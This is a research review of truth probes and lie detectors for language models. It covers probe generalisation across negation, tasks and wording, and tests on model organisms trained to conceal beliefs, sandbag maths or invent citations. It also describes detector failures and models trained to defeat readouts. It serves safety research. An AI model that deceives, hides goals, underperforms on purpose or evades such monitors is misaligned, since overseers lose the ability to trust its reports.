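A truth probe is useful for eliciting latent knowledge only if it works on statements unlike those in its training data. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers disagreed about how widely a single truth direction applies, and some called truth directions universal. "Universal" can mean that the same direction works across topics, such as cities and chemical elements; across logical forms, such as plain, negated and joined sentences; or across tasks and instructions, so that a probe trained on simple statements could also check quiz answers, sums or summaries.

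There is strong evidence that one direction works across topics, at least for simple facts. There is also good evidence that it works across logical forms in the middle layers of fairly capable models. Transfer across tasks and instructions is partial and hard to predict. Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 70 billion weights, which are older and less capable than the leading models of 2026, so applying it to current models is an extrapolation.

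### A second direction that flips with negation

Classifiers trained on affirmative statements had failed on negated ones, and Marks and Tegmark had suggested that a second feature was responsible. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, measured such a feature and found it in six models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. They approximate a statement's activation vector as

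a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation of statements in the same dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

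In affirmative statements p is always 1, so the true and false examples differ along t_G + t_P, and a difference-in-means probe learns that sum. Suppose t_G lies along one axis and t_P along another at right angles to it. Leaving out μ, a probe trained only on affirmative statements gives these scores, where a positive score means "true":

| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | True affirmative | False affirmative | True negated | False negated |
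|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −5 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | −5 | 3 | −3 |

In the first row, for example, the probe is (1, 2) and a true negated statement lies at (1, −2), so the statement's score is 1 − 4 = −3. The probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly in all three rows, so any errors on negated statements don't show up in its training data. On negated statements, it is always wrong if t_P is longer, can't tell true from false if the two are equal, and is always right if t_G is longer. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

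Bürger and colleagues tested this mainly on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, using layer-12 activations at the last token of each statement. The statements covered six topics: cities, Spanish words, chemical symbols, classes of animals, inventors and assorted scientific facts. Each topic had between 164 and 1,496 affirmative statements and a negated version of each. When they learned the directions from five topics and tested them on the sixth, t_G had an AUROC close to 1 for both kinds of statement. The AUROC for t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the formula predicts.

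They also built a classifier that combines t_G with a direction for polarity, so it can set different thresholds for affirmative and negated statements. On unseen topics it was 93.9 per cent accurate, against 94.6 for logistic regression, 92.2 for difference in means and 84.8 for contrast-consistent search (CCS). An ordinary probe therefore transfers across these topics just as well once its training data include negations. The new classifier did better than logistic regression and CCS on statements joined by "and" or "or", and it was only a few points less accurate on German translations than in English.

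It had a larger advantage on role-played conversations, such as one in which an estate agent hides a termite problem from a buyer. It was 93.8 per cent accurate on these, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression. The test used 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths from 208 replies that one of the researchers had sorted by hand.

Bürger and colleagues say they have shown only that truth takes up at least two dimensions. Even after they removed both directions from the activations, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the probe did not transfer to other topics. LLaMA3-8B therefore seems to have features that coincide with truth within one topic, alongside the direction the topics share, and a probe trained on a single topic can pick up either.

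### Training on many datasets

A more direct way to look for a shared direction is to train one probe on many kinds of data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. A hyperplane here is the flat boundary a linear probe draws between "true" and "false". The researchers collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, trained on 14 of the tasks and tested on the other three, which were answering questions from memory, summarising articles and completing sentences.

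A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, the set of common misconceptions that Li and colleagues had used for steering, did badly. On LLaMA2-7b-chat it was 82 per cent accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but only 54 per cent accurate on the eight test datasets. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63 per cent on the same datasets. Training on all 14 tasks raised the probes' accuracy considerably:

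| Method, tested on tasks absent from training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 60.9 |
| Asking the model, with worked examples | 64.8 |
| Logistic regression | 69.2 |
| Difference in means | 70.5 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 77.7 |

Accuracy generally rose as the researchers added tasks, but adding examples from each dataset made little difference, with ten working about as well as 800. On Mistral-7b, the difference-in-means probe reached 77.1 per cent, nearly 13 points more than the better of the two baselines. On LLaMA2-13b-chat it reached 73.9 per cent, only about one point more than asking the model.

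These results support a shared component, but they don't show that one direction is enough. When logistic regression could also train on examples from the test datasets, its average accuracy rose from 69 to 79 per cent, which means much of the useful information was specific to each dataset. The probe also combines attention heads from many layers. With the settings that usually worked best, it could use up to 82 heads of 128 numbers each, so its boundary lies in a much larger space than one layer's activations.

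Another possible problem is that GPT-4-turbo wrote the false answers for most tasks with a single reference answer, so a probe might partly detect GPT-4's style. Style can't fully explain the results, because four of the test datasets come with their own wrong options, and the difference-in-means probe was more accurate on all four than asking the model.

### How other sentences shift the verdict

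People usually give a model more than one sentence at a time. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested how earlier sentences affect a probe's score for a later one. It used two Llama2 models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, and two versions of OLMo-7b. One dataset consists of school science questions, such as when New York has its shortest period of daylight. Each prompt first calls a premise, such as "December is during the winter for New York", correct or incorrect, then does the same for an answer to the question. The probe scores the sentence about the answer.

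Relevant premises shifted the probe's probabilities in the expected direction. A logistic regression probe on Llama2-7b, trained without premises, gave sentences an average probability of 0.50 when no premise came first. The average rose to 0.75 after a supporting premise and fell to 0.25 after a contradicting one. When the prompt called the supporting premise incorrect, the average was still 0.61. Schouten and colleagues do not count this alone as an error, because a model might reasonably rely on its own estimate of whether the premise is true instead of the label in the prompt.

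Irrelevant premises are harder to excuse. Schouten and colleagues replaced the letters of each premise with random characters, or used a premise that did not bear on the answer, and measured

error = |p(with irrelevant premise) − p(alone)| / |p(with relevant premise) − p(alone)|

The same probe scored 0.89 for random characters and 0.85 for unrelated premises, where an ideal probe would score 0. Irrelevant text therefore changed its output almost as much as real evidence did. Training the probe on examples with premises reduced these scores to 0.43 and 0.56.

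Schouten and colleagues also moved a premise's activations in Llama2-13b backwards along the truth direction. This lowered the probability of the conclusions the premise supported by up to about ten percentage points, so the model seems to use the direction when it combines sentences. They still conclude that the probes' outputs are too incoherent to count as a model's beliefs. The incoherence could come from the probes or the models, though the errors appeared with several probe-training methods.

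### Negation depends on the model and the layer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, proposed that the failure on negated statements comes from weak models, not from weak probes. They present truth probes as a promising approach to eliciting latent knowledge. For each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions:

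| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The trend fits their proposal, although they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. They also used only one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Affirmative and negated statements may agree better at a different layer.

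Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined every layer and found that the choice of layer matters a great deal. They trained probes on plain statements about which country a city is in, using four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, however, probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. Probes in the middle layers worked well on negations too.

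The scores in the table above explain this reversal. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10 per cent, as in the first row. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33 per cent, as in the second row. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, as in the third row. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B.

Bürger and colleagues had analysed LLaMA3-8B at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as a stage in the model's processing, not a lasting property of how it represents truth. Bao and colleagues had also used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, so their probes' failures on two topics may be partly due to the choice of layer. But Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layers, so the use of an early layer can't explain their result.

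A researcher who has only affirmative training statements can easily miss that a probe labels negated statements backwards. The layer 5 probe makes this error and the layer 20 probe does not, yet both are equally accurate on the training topic. Adding negated statements to the training data, or using a few to choose the layer, largely solves the problem for simple facts.

### From statements to questions, counts and sums

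Bao and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on simple affirmative and negated statements could judge answers to questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes transferred to MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and to quiz questions from TriviaQA. They did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally helped, and on MMLU, making three of the five examples wrong had almost no effect. These wrong examples are a milder test than Schouten and colleagues' premises, because a wrong answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another.

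The practical gain was modest. Bao and colleagues had the model answer each TriviaQA question 20 times and kept the answers that the probe classified as true. This raised accuracy from 55 to 64 per cent while keeping 80 per cent of the answers. These figures imply that the probe kept about 93 per cent of the right answers but also almost two-thirds of the wrong ones.

Transfer was weaker when a model had to work something out. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements that needed different amounts of counting or arithmetic, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names, or "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". These are some of their results for layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

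| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with one operation | Plain, negated and joined statements about cities | 0.96 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | Below 0.65 |
| Counting in a list of two cities | Counting in a list of five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting in a list of five cities | Counting in a list of five cities | 0.82 |

The first result is striking because statements about sums and cities have almost nothing in common except that they are true or false. The last two rows show that a probe can fail even when the activations contain much of the information it needs. With two cities, a model can check both, as it would for two joined statements. The difficulty began with three cities, where the model had to keep count.

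Part of the failure may come from the models rather than the probes. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions, and a probe cannot recover a count that the model never completed. The harder statements were also longer, and the researchers could not rule out an effect of length.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found even less in common between tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, they trained linear classifiers to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. Classifiers trained on different tasks had dissimilar directions, and those trained on one task did not work on others. When training forced each classifier to use few activations, classifiers for different tasks used almost entirely different ones. Combining several classifiers did not solve the problem, probably because the activations for each task form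 a separate cluster.

Directions that overlap little can still transfer between tasks. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), the directions learned from science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA had pairwise cosine similarities of at most 0.31 in all five models. Yet the direction from science questions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 12.9 points for Gemma, 8.6 for Llama and 4.8 for Qwen, compared with choosing the model's most probable answer.

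### Unfamiliar wording

When a probe fails on new text, either the direction has changed or the activations no longer separate true from false at all. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for the second problem in ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They altered the wording of statements, then trained and tested new probes on the altered versions, so that no probe had to transfer from one wording to another. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order used by Yoda in *Star Wars*, translated statements into French and Spanish, and negated them.

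On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. On altered versions, the AUROC fell as the text became less probable to the model. Haller and colleagues take low probability as a sign that text is less like the training data. They found the same decline on every dataset they tried, including questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. The model's own true-or-false answers got worse more steeply than the probes did.

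Negation did not hurt performance in this test. Together with Bao and colleagues' results, this suggests that a model can represent the truth of negated statements clearly, but along a different direction than for affirmative statements. In that case, a probe trained on one form would fail on the other, but a new probe trained on the other form would work.

In Haller and colleagues' study, translation did more damage than its effect on probability would suggest. This seems to conflict with Bürger and colleagues' good results in German. One possible reason is that a native speaker checked the German translations, whereas Haller and colleagues used machine translation, and any mistranslation could have changed whether a statement was true.

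Stability did not increase with model size. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study, lost separation fastest of the models compared, and Gemma-3 4B lost it slowest. This is compatible with the trend that Bao and colleagues found, since a larger model may treat affirmative and negated sentences alike and still handle misspelled ones badly. But it suggests that not every kind of generality improves with scale. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their alterations, such as random punctuation, are unlikely in ordinary use.

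### Instructions, and a direction fitted to every domain

Asking a model to judge a statement can also change the direction a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, the directions from the two versions were almost at right angles, while different wordings of the request gave similar directions. In some layers, probes trained on bare statements were much less accurate when the request was added.

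The instruction also sometimes helped. With it, probes trained on sums with two operations transferred to facts about cities with an AUROC of 0.96, but without it they transferred only weakly. When the researchers kept the request but dropped the final "Answer:", the direction was again close to the one for bare statements. A meaningless opening sentence, "Green table running bright", also changed the direction, though by less.

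A cosine similarity near zero sounds like proof that two probes detect different things, but it is weak evidence. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a measure that takes into account how much the activations vary in each direction:

similarity = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √((w_A · Σ w_A) × (w_B · Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 0.01. Probes with directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) both rank statements almost entirely by the first coordinate, because the second hardly varies. Their corrected similarity is 0.995, although the directions are nearly opposite by ordinary cosine similarity (−0.92). Across pairs of datasets, the corrected measure explained 98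 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity.

Ying and colleagues tested probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others. They did little better than chance, with AUROCs of about 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user and when familiar true and false statements followed an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person.

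In the dishonest-person test, Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie, because the user expects falsehoods. A probe that still tracked factual truth perfectly would therefore score close to 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would score close to 1. A score of 0.55 means that the instruction disturbed the probe's ranking of true and false statements, as well as changing the labels.

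Training data can hide whether a probe tracks truth or something that coincides with it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes trained only in contexts where a model complies with its instructions. In this data, truth can't be distinguished from the answer that the instructions prescribe, so the probe may fail in other contexts even though a linear classifier could still recover the truth from the activations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) introduces test sets for telling truth apart from such alternatives, in which true statements are improbable, contradict the beliefs of a character the model is playing, or break an instruction.

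When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together, it performed well on each of them. They conclude that general and specialised truth directions both exist, and that poor transfer from one domain to another does not rule out a general one. However, the general direction was of little use for steering. Moving activations along it slightly reduced the model's confidence in correct answers, while moving them along the specialised directions increased it. One of the training sets counts true statements as lies, so a direction that fits all the sets can't be tracking factual truth alone.

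The joint probe was trained on labelled examples from every domain it was tested on, including the two where the other probes failed. Its success shows that a linear probe can fit all these domains at once, but not that it would work in a new setting where nobody has labels.

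## Tests on models that lie

Burns and colleagues suggested lie detection as a good stress test for contrast-consistent search (CCS), but did not try the method on lying models. They imagined an AI trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players can gain by deceiving each other. Such an AI might still represent which of its statements were lies, and a probe could then detect them. By 2026, researchers had built many lying models and tested detectors on them. Probes often detected lies that models were prompted to tell, but did much worse on lies that models had learned to tell in training. The study that checked its models' beliefs most carefully tested newer detectors but not CCS.

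### When a false answer is a lie

In most of this research, a statement counts as a lie only if it is false and the model disbelieves it. Strategic deception means systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence.

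As with the quirky models, a false answer may be a reflex rather than a lie. Smith and colleagues compare it to a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The owner thinks the dog needed the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Changing the situation can help distinguish a reflex from a lie. If the dog keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably not reasoning about what the owner believes.

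Prompts cause other difficulties. A model told to play a deceptive character may just be following instructions in a fiction. A prompt can also seem to change what the model believes, which would make its false answer sincere. A lie detector that gives no warning may then be right, but the test will count this as a missed lie.

### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of model organisms with public weights. A model organism is a model that researchers train to show a behaviour, such as lying, so that they can test detectors on it. For three of the families, including models that underperform unless the prompt contains a password, the developers had checked only the behaviour, not the belief behind it. For three others, a learned association could explain the evidence as well as a belief could. One such model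 gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data, but it may have learned which hints to give without representing the word.

The strongest case was "Gender Secret", a set of models that deny knowing the user's gender but treat every user as a woman or, in another version, as a man. But the original female version assumed the user was male in 23 per cent of Cooney and colleagues' new tests.

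They therefore trained their own organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. They chose seven hidden behaviours, including both versions of Gender Secret, deliberately failing at maths questions in English, and inventing academic citations about AI safety. One behaviour did not produce consistent lies in Qwen 3.5, which left 13 organisms.

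For each behaviour, Cooney and colleagues wrote a prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it. They collected the model's answers to about 2,000 questions under this prompt, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and fine-tuned the model on the corrected answers without the prompt. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, one fine-tuned model reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", the feminine form of "I went". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny it, then answers that it has no information about this.

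Cooney and colleagues kept only replies whose reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief. But they had also trained the reasoning, so it might itself be a learned habit. To check, they gave the Gender Secret and maths organisms new questions where the belief was relevant but not asked about, such as translations that depend on the user's gender. The Gender Secret organisms acted on the trained gender in 60 per cent of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78 per cent for Qwen 3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of new problems, including one disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle.

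This is better evidence of a contrary belief than there is for most earlier model organisms. Requiring such evidence also limits the test, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because proving that a model holds a contrary belief is itself a kind of lie detection. The test could not have included a lie whose underlying belief showed up nowhere.

### Prompted lies and trained-in lies

Cooney and colleagues built a set of prompted lies called Varied Deception. It uses trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. The model answers each question twice, once with one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty and once with one of 64 that encourage lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction.

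They tested four detectors:

- The Apollo probe, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), learns to tell whether a prompt asked the model to be honest or deceptive. The training statements are the same under both prompts and stop before it is clear whether they are true, as in "The blue whale is the".
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether its last message was a lie, then reads the activations at its yes or no. Its training conversations include lies that the model goes on to admit and lies that it goes on to deny.
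- The Unrelated Questions classifier, from Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023), asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie. It looks for a pattern in the log probabilities ("logprobs") of the answers.
- The chain-of-thought judge is another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reasoning and the answer but not the system prompt. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counts as a lie.

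Like truth probes, the two probes use activations, but they were trained on examples of honest and dishonest behaviour rather than true and false statements. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about truth probes.

All four detectors tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights. The rank correlation between capability and detector performance ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. The trend was loose, and the Apollo probe scored 0.64 on Qwen3-4B and 0.95 on Qwen 3.5 27B, but 0.84 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model tested. Some of the judge's improvement probably comes from having a chain of thought to read, since it scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and the Gemma 2 and 3 models, which do not write one.

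Each score is a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag. A detector that never flags anything scores 0.5. The next table compares the median scores on prompted lies with those on the 13 trained organisms.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained-in | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
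| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but it still tended to rank lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. Much of its failure therefore came from the cut-off, which Cooney and colleagues had set so that the probe would flag 1 per cent of ordinary replies. The Did-You-Lie probe was no better at ranking answers, but its cut-off transferred better.

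Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies while flagging 1 per cent of honest replies. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the cut-off for flagging a reply using scores for individual tokens, although the probe judges a reply by its average score. Correcting this reduced the detection rate on a role-playing dataset from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

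The drop on trained organisms has more than one cause. The trivia lies are about the world, whereas an organism lies about itself, for example when it denies knowing the user's gender. To separate the effect of this difference from that of fine-tuning, Cooney and colleagues gave the original Gender Secret prompts to a Qwen 3.5 that had not been fine-tuned. The Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions were already close to chance, so they failed on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline on the trained organism.

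The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms, by far the best result. The score is high partly because Cooney and colleagues verified the beliefs by keeping only replies that revealed them in writing, which the judge could read. The judge might do much worse on a model that also concealed its aims in its reasoning.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as a 95 per cent probability that it lacks a particular hidden goal. They think detectors could still help as one auditing tool among several. Their model organisms come from two closely related models and learned to lie by copying prompted behaviour. This should have made their lies more similar to prompted lies than lies that arise in other ways would be, yet detector performance still fell sharply.

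A similar gap appears without any training to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports overall AUROCs of 0.94 for a detector on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B. These averages combine deception the model was instructed to produce with spontaneous deception. In a separate comparison, AUROCs were 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed deception but 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous deception.

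### One probe for every kind of deception

Liars' Bench, by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025), collects honest and lying replies from open models. The models were prompted to lie in some cases and trained to lie in others. Cooney and colleagues report that activation probes and logprob classifiers had balanced accuracies near chance in many of its settings.

Some of the labels in Liars' Bench are doubtful, though. In one setting, a model answers a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge correctly when the wording is harmless and incorrectly when the question is framed as harmful. The benchmark counts the wrong answer as a lie told to avoid helping with harm. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key. It disagreed with the key for 34 per cent of the replies labelled as lies and 13 per cent of those labelled honest. The checking model also makes mistakes,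 but errors in the answer key may make a detector's score in this setting too low.

Low scores may also come from treating all kinds of deception alike. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 versions of the Apollo probe on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The choice of honest and dishonest prompts explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7 per cent and the statements 2.5 per cent. Results were similar on Llama 3.3 70B, where the prompts explained 71.0 per cent.

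They then wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets, some from Liars' Bench:

| Probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best deception-specific probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe using the results it was supposed to predict. Still, when they split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 6.25 per cent expected by chance. They recommend that developers decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. That helps only if a developer can anticipate how a model will deceive.

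The original probe's performance varied widely across datasets. In one Liars' Bench setting, a game in which the model tries to be convincing, its AUROC was 0.984. On a set of known facts from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, its AUROC was 0.374, so it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, a prompt asks the model to protect Boeing's reputation as its spokesperson, but the model answers truthfully about faulty software in the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged this answer as deceptive, while a probe for outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. Probes trained on the evaluation datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained information that separated honest from deceptive replies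 in each set.

A different response is to build a more powerful probe. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes one that combines activations from all layers and token positions and is trained on a more varied set of falsehoods than earlier probes were. It reports that probes can effectively detect sabotage and deception that a model does not put into words. Its tests include models that lie about a hidden goal, where earlier work had found probes ineffective.

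### Misleading without saying anything false

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of Samuel Bronston, who was asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account.

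To test whether language models can mislead in this way, Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer and one that was misleading but not false. For a question about which industry Broadcom operates in, the misleading answer was "Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs". Berger told three models to deceive without lying and gave them two worked examples. Gemma-2-9b chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B 67 times, well above the 32 or so expected by chance. Mistral-7B chose it only 22 times. Without the examples, Llama's count fell to 34.

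Berger then trained truth probes on Azaria and Mitchell's statements and ran them on all three kinds of answer. One version used bare statements in training and testing, and the other put each statement after a question, as in a conversation. The table shows the percentage of answers that each probe classified as false, which Berger counts as detecting deception.

| Model | Text | Lies (%) | Misleading answers (%) | Honest answers (%) |
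|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Bare statements | 83.5 | 53.6 | 22.7 |
| Llama | Dialogue | 83.5 | 74.2 | 7.2 |
| Mistral | Bare statements | 79.4 | 56.7 | 27.8 |
| Mistral | Dialogue | 64.9 | 82.5 | 18.6 |
| Gemma | Bare statements | 83.5 | 47.4 | 17.5 |
| Gemma | Dialogue | 80.4 | 63.9 | 5.2 |

The probes for bare statements caught significantly more lies than misleading answers on all three models. A probe that tracked only falsity would have flagged none of the misleading answers, because they are not false. It could therefore be a perfect truth probe and still fail to detect deception like Bronston's. The actual probes flagged about half of the misleading answers, so they were responding to something besides falsity.

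The dialogue probes flagged more of the misleading answers and fewer of the honest ones. Berger suggests that they may detect a statement's role in a conversation as well as its truth. They may also simply detect that an answer does not fit the question. For example, one misleading reply to a question about what hippopotamuses eat describes the prey of African predators. A probe that detects this mismatch might flag innocent changes of subject and miss a relevant half-truth. *Did you lie?* does not address answers that are misleading but true, since its definition of lying requires a false statement.

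Putting training statements into dialogue may also help a truth probe work on chat-formatted text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports that a probe trained on plain factual statements can perform poorly on such text.

Berger also proposes probing for what a model represents its listener as believing. A statement would then count as deceptive if the model expects it to give the listener a belief the model represents as false, even if the statement itself is true. This would require reliable measurements of both the model's own beliefs and the beliefs it attributes to the listener. Berger's experiment did not test this idea, and the models in it may have chosen misleading answers only because they were following instructions.

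### Reading an answer that a model withholds

A detector can also look for the correct answer instead of judging whether a reply is deceptive. Recovering an answer that the model does not give is closer to the original aim of eliciting latent knowledge, and EleutherAI had already done this in some cases with its quirky models. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one.

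The model receives a multiple-choice question, and the method records its activations at the last token of each option. On questions that the model is known to answer correctly, Dingeto computes

w = average of (activation for the correct option − mean activation for the wrong options)

For a new question, the method picks the option whose activation lies furthest along w and treats it as the one the model recognises as correct. When eight models were prompted to contradict what they knew, the method found the right option with a balanced accuracy between 0.70 and 0.87. Guessing among four options would score 0.25. On questions the models could not answer, the method scored between 0.28 and 0.40.

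When there are only two options, a probe can succeed by reversing the model's wrong output. One such probe scored 0.985 but fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. The method based on w still worked in the same test. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B and fell near the output.

Dingeto also found a direction without labels, by subtracting each question's average from its options' activations and taking the top principal component. Dingeto used labels only to choose the component and score the result. The direction was 81.2 per cent accurate on MMLU exam questions, compared with 82.5 per cent for the labelled version. The method resembles the clustering method Burns and colleagues tried alongside CCS.

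The method can help distinguish a model that withholds an answer from one that doesn't have it. It identified the correct option with 0.93 accuracy on a password-locked model built by other researchers. When Dingeto trained Gemma to forget hazardous knowledge, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never been able to answer. The password-locked model may have been responding automatically, so a high score shows that the answer is available inside the model, but not that the model is lying. Dingeto also reports that a model can be trained so that the readout fails.

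## What the papers kept of the worst-case problem

The main papers on truth probes kept the aim of the 2021 problem, which was to find out what a model knows when people can't check the answer. They dropped its standard, which rejects a method if anyone can tell one plausible story in which it fails. Truth probes fail that standard because a feature that tracks what people would believe can pass the same checks as one that tracks the truth. This does not settle how well probes will work in practice. Christiano himself thought it more likely than not that future models would represent truth simply enough for a probe to find, at least for some time after they surpassed human ability.

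### What each paper took from the 2021 report

Four of the papers cite the 2021 report for different purposes:

| Paper | Where it cites the report | What for | Stated goal | Worst-case standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Related work | A similar aim, framed differently | Answer yes-no questions correctly from unlabelled activations | Openly set aside |
| Marks and Tegmark | Introduction | The aim of telling whether a model believes a statement | Find out whether models represent truth in the same way across varied statements | Outside the scope, which is simple and uncontroversial statements |
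| Farquhar and colleagues | Introduction and related work | A way to detect dishonesty | Test whether unsupervised methods find knowledge | Discussed in a separate forum post |
| Mallen and colleagues | Introduction | The approach they extend | Find patterns in activations that robustly track the truth | Replaced by two specific distribution shifts |

Burns and colleagues are the most explicit about how their problem differs from ELK. They write that both concern knowledge that humans cannot evaluate, but that ELK frames this "as a worst-case theoretical problem". They treat it as an empirical problem on which progress is possible with current models.

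Mallen and colleagues stay closer to the original problem. They assume a model that knows a great deal but whose answers nobody can trust, and they see the main difficulty as finding patterns that still work on questions people can't verify. But their probes only have to work under shifts to hard questions and to untruthful answers, whereas the 2021 breaker could choose any plausible scenario.

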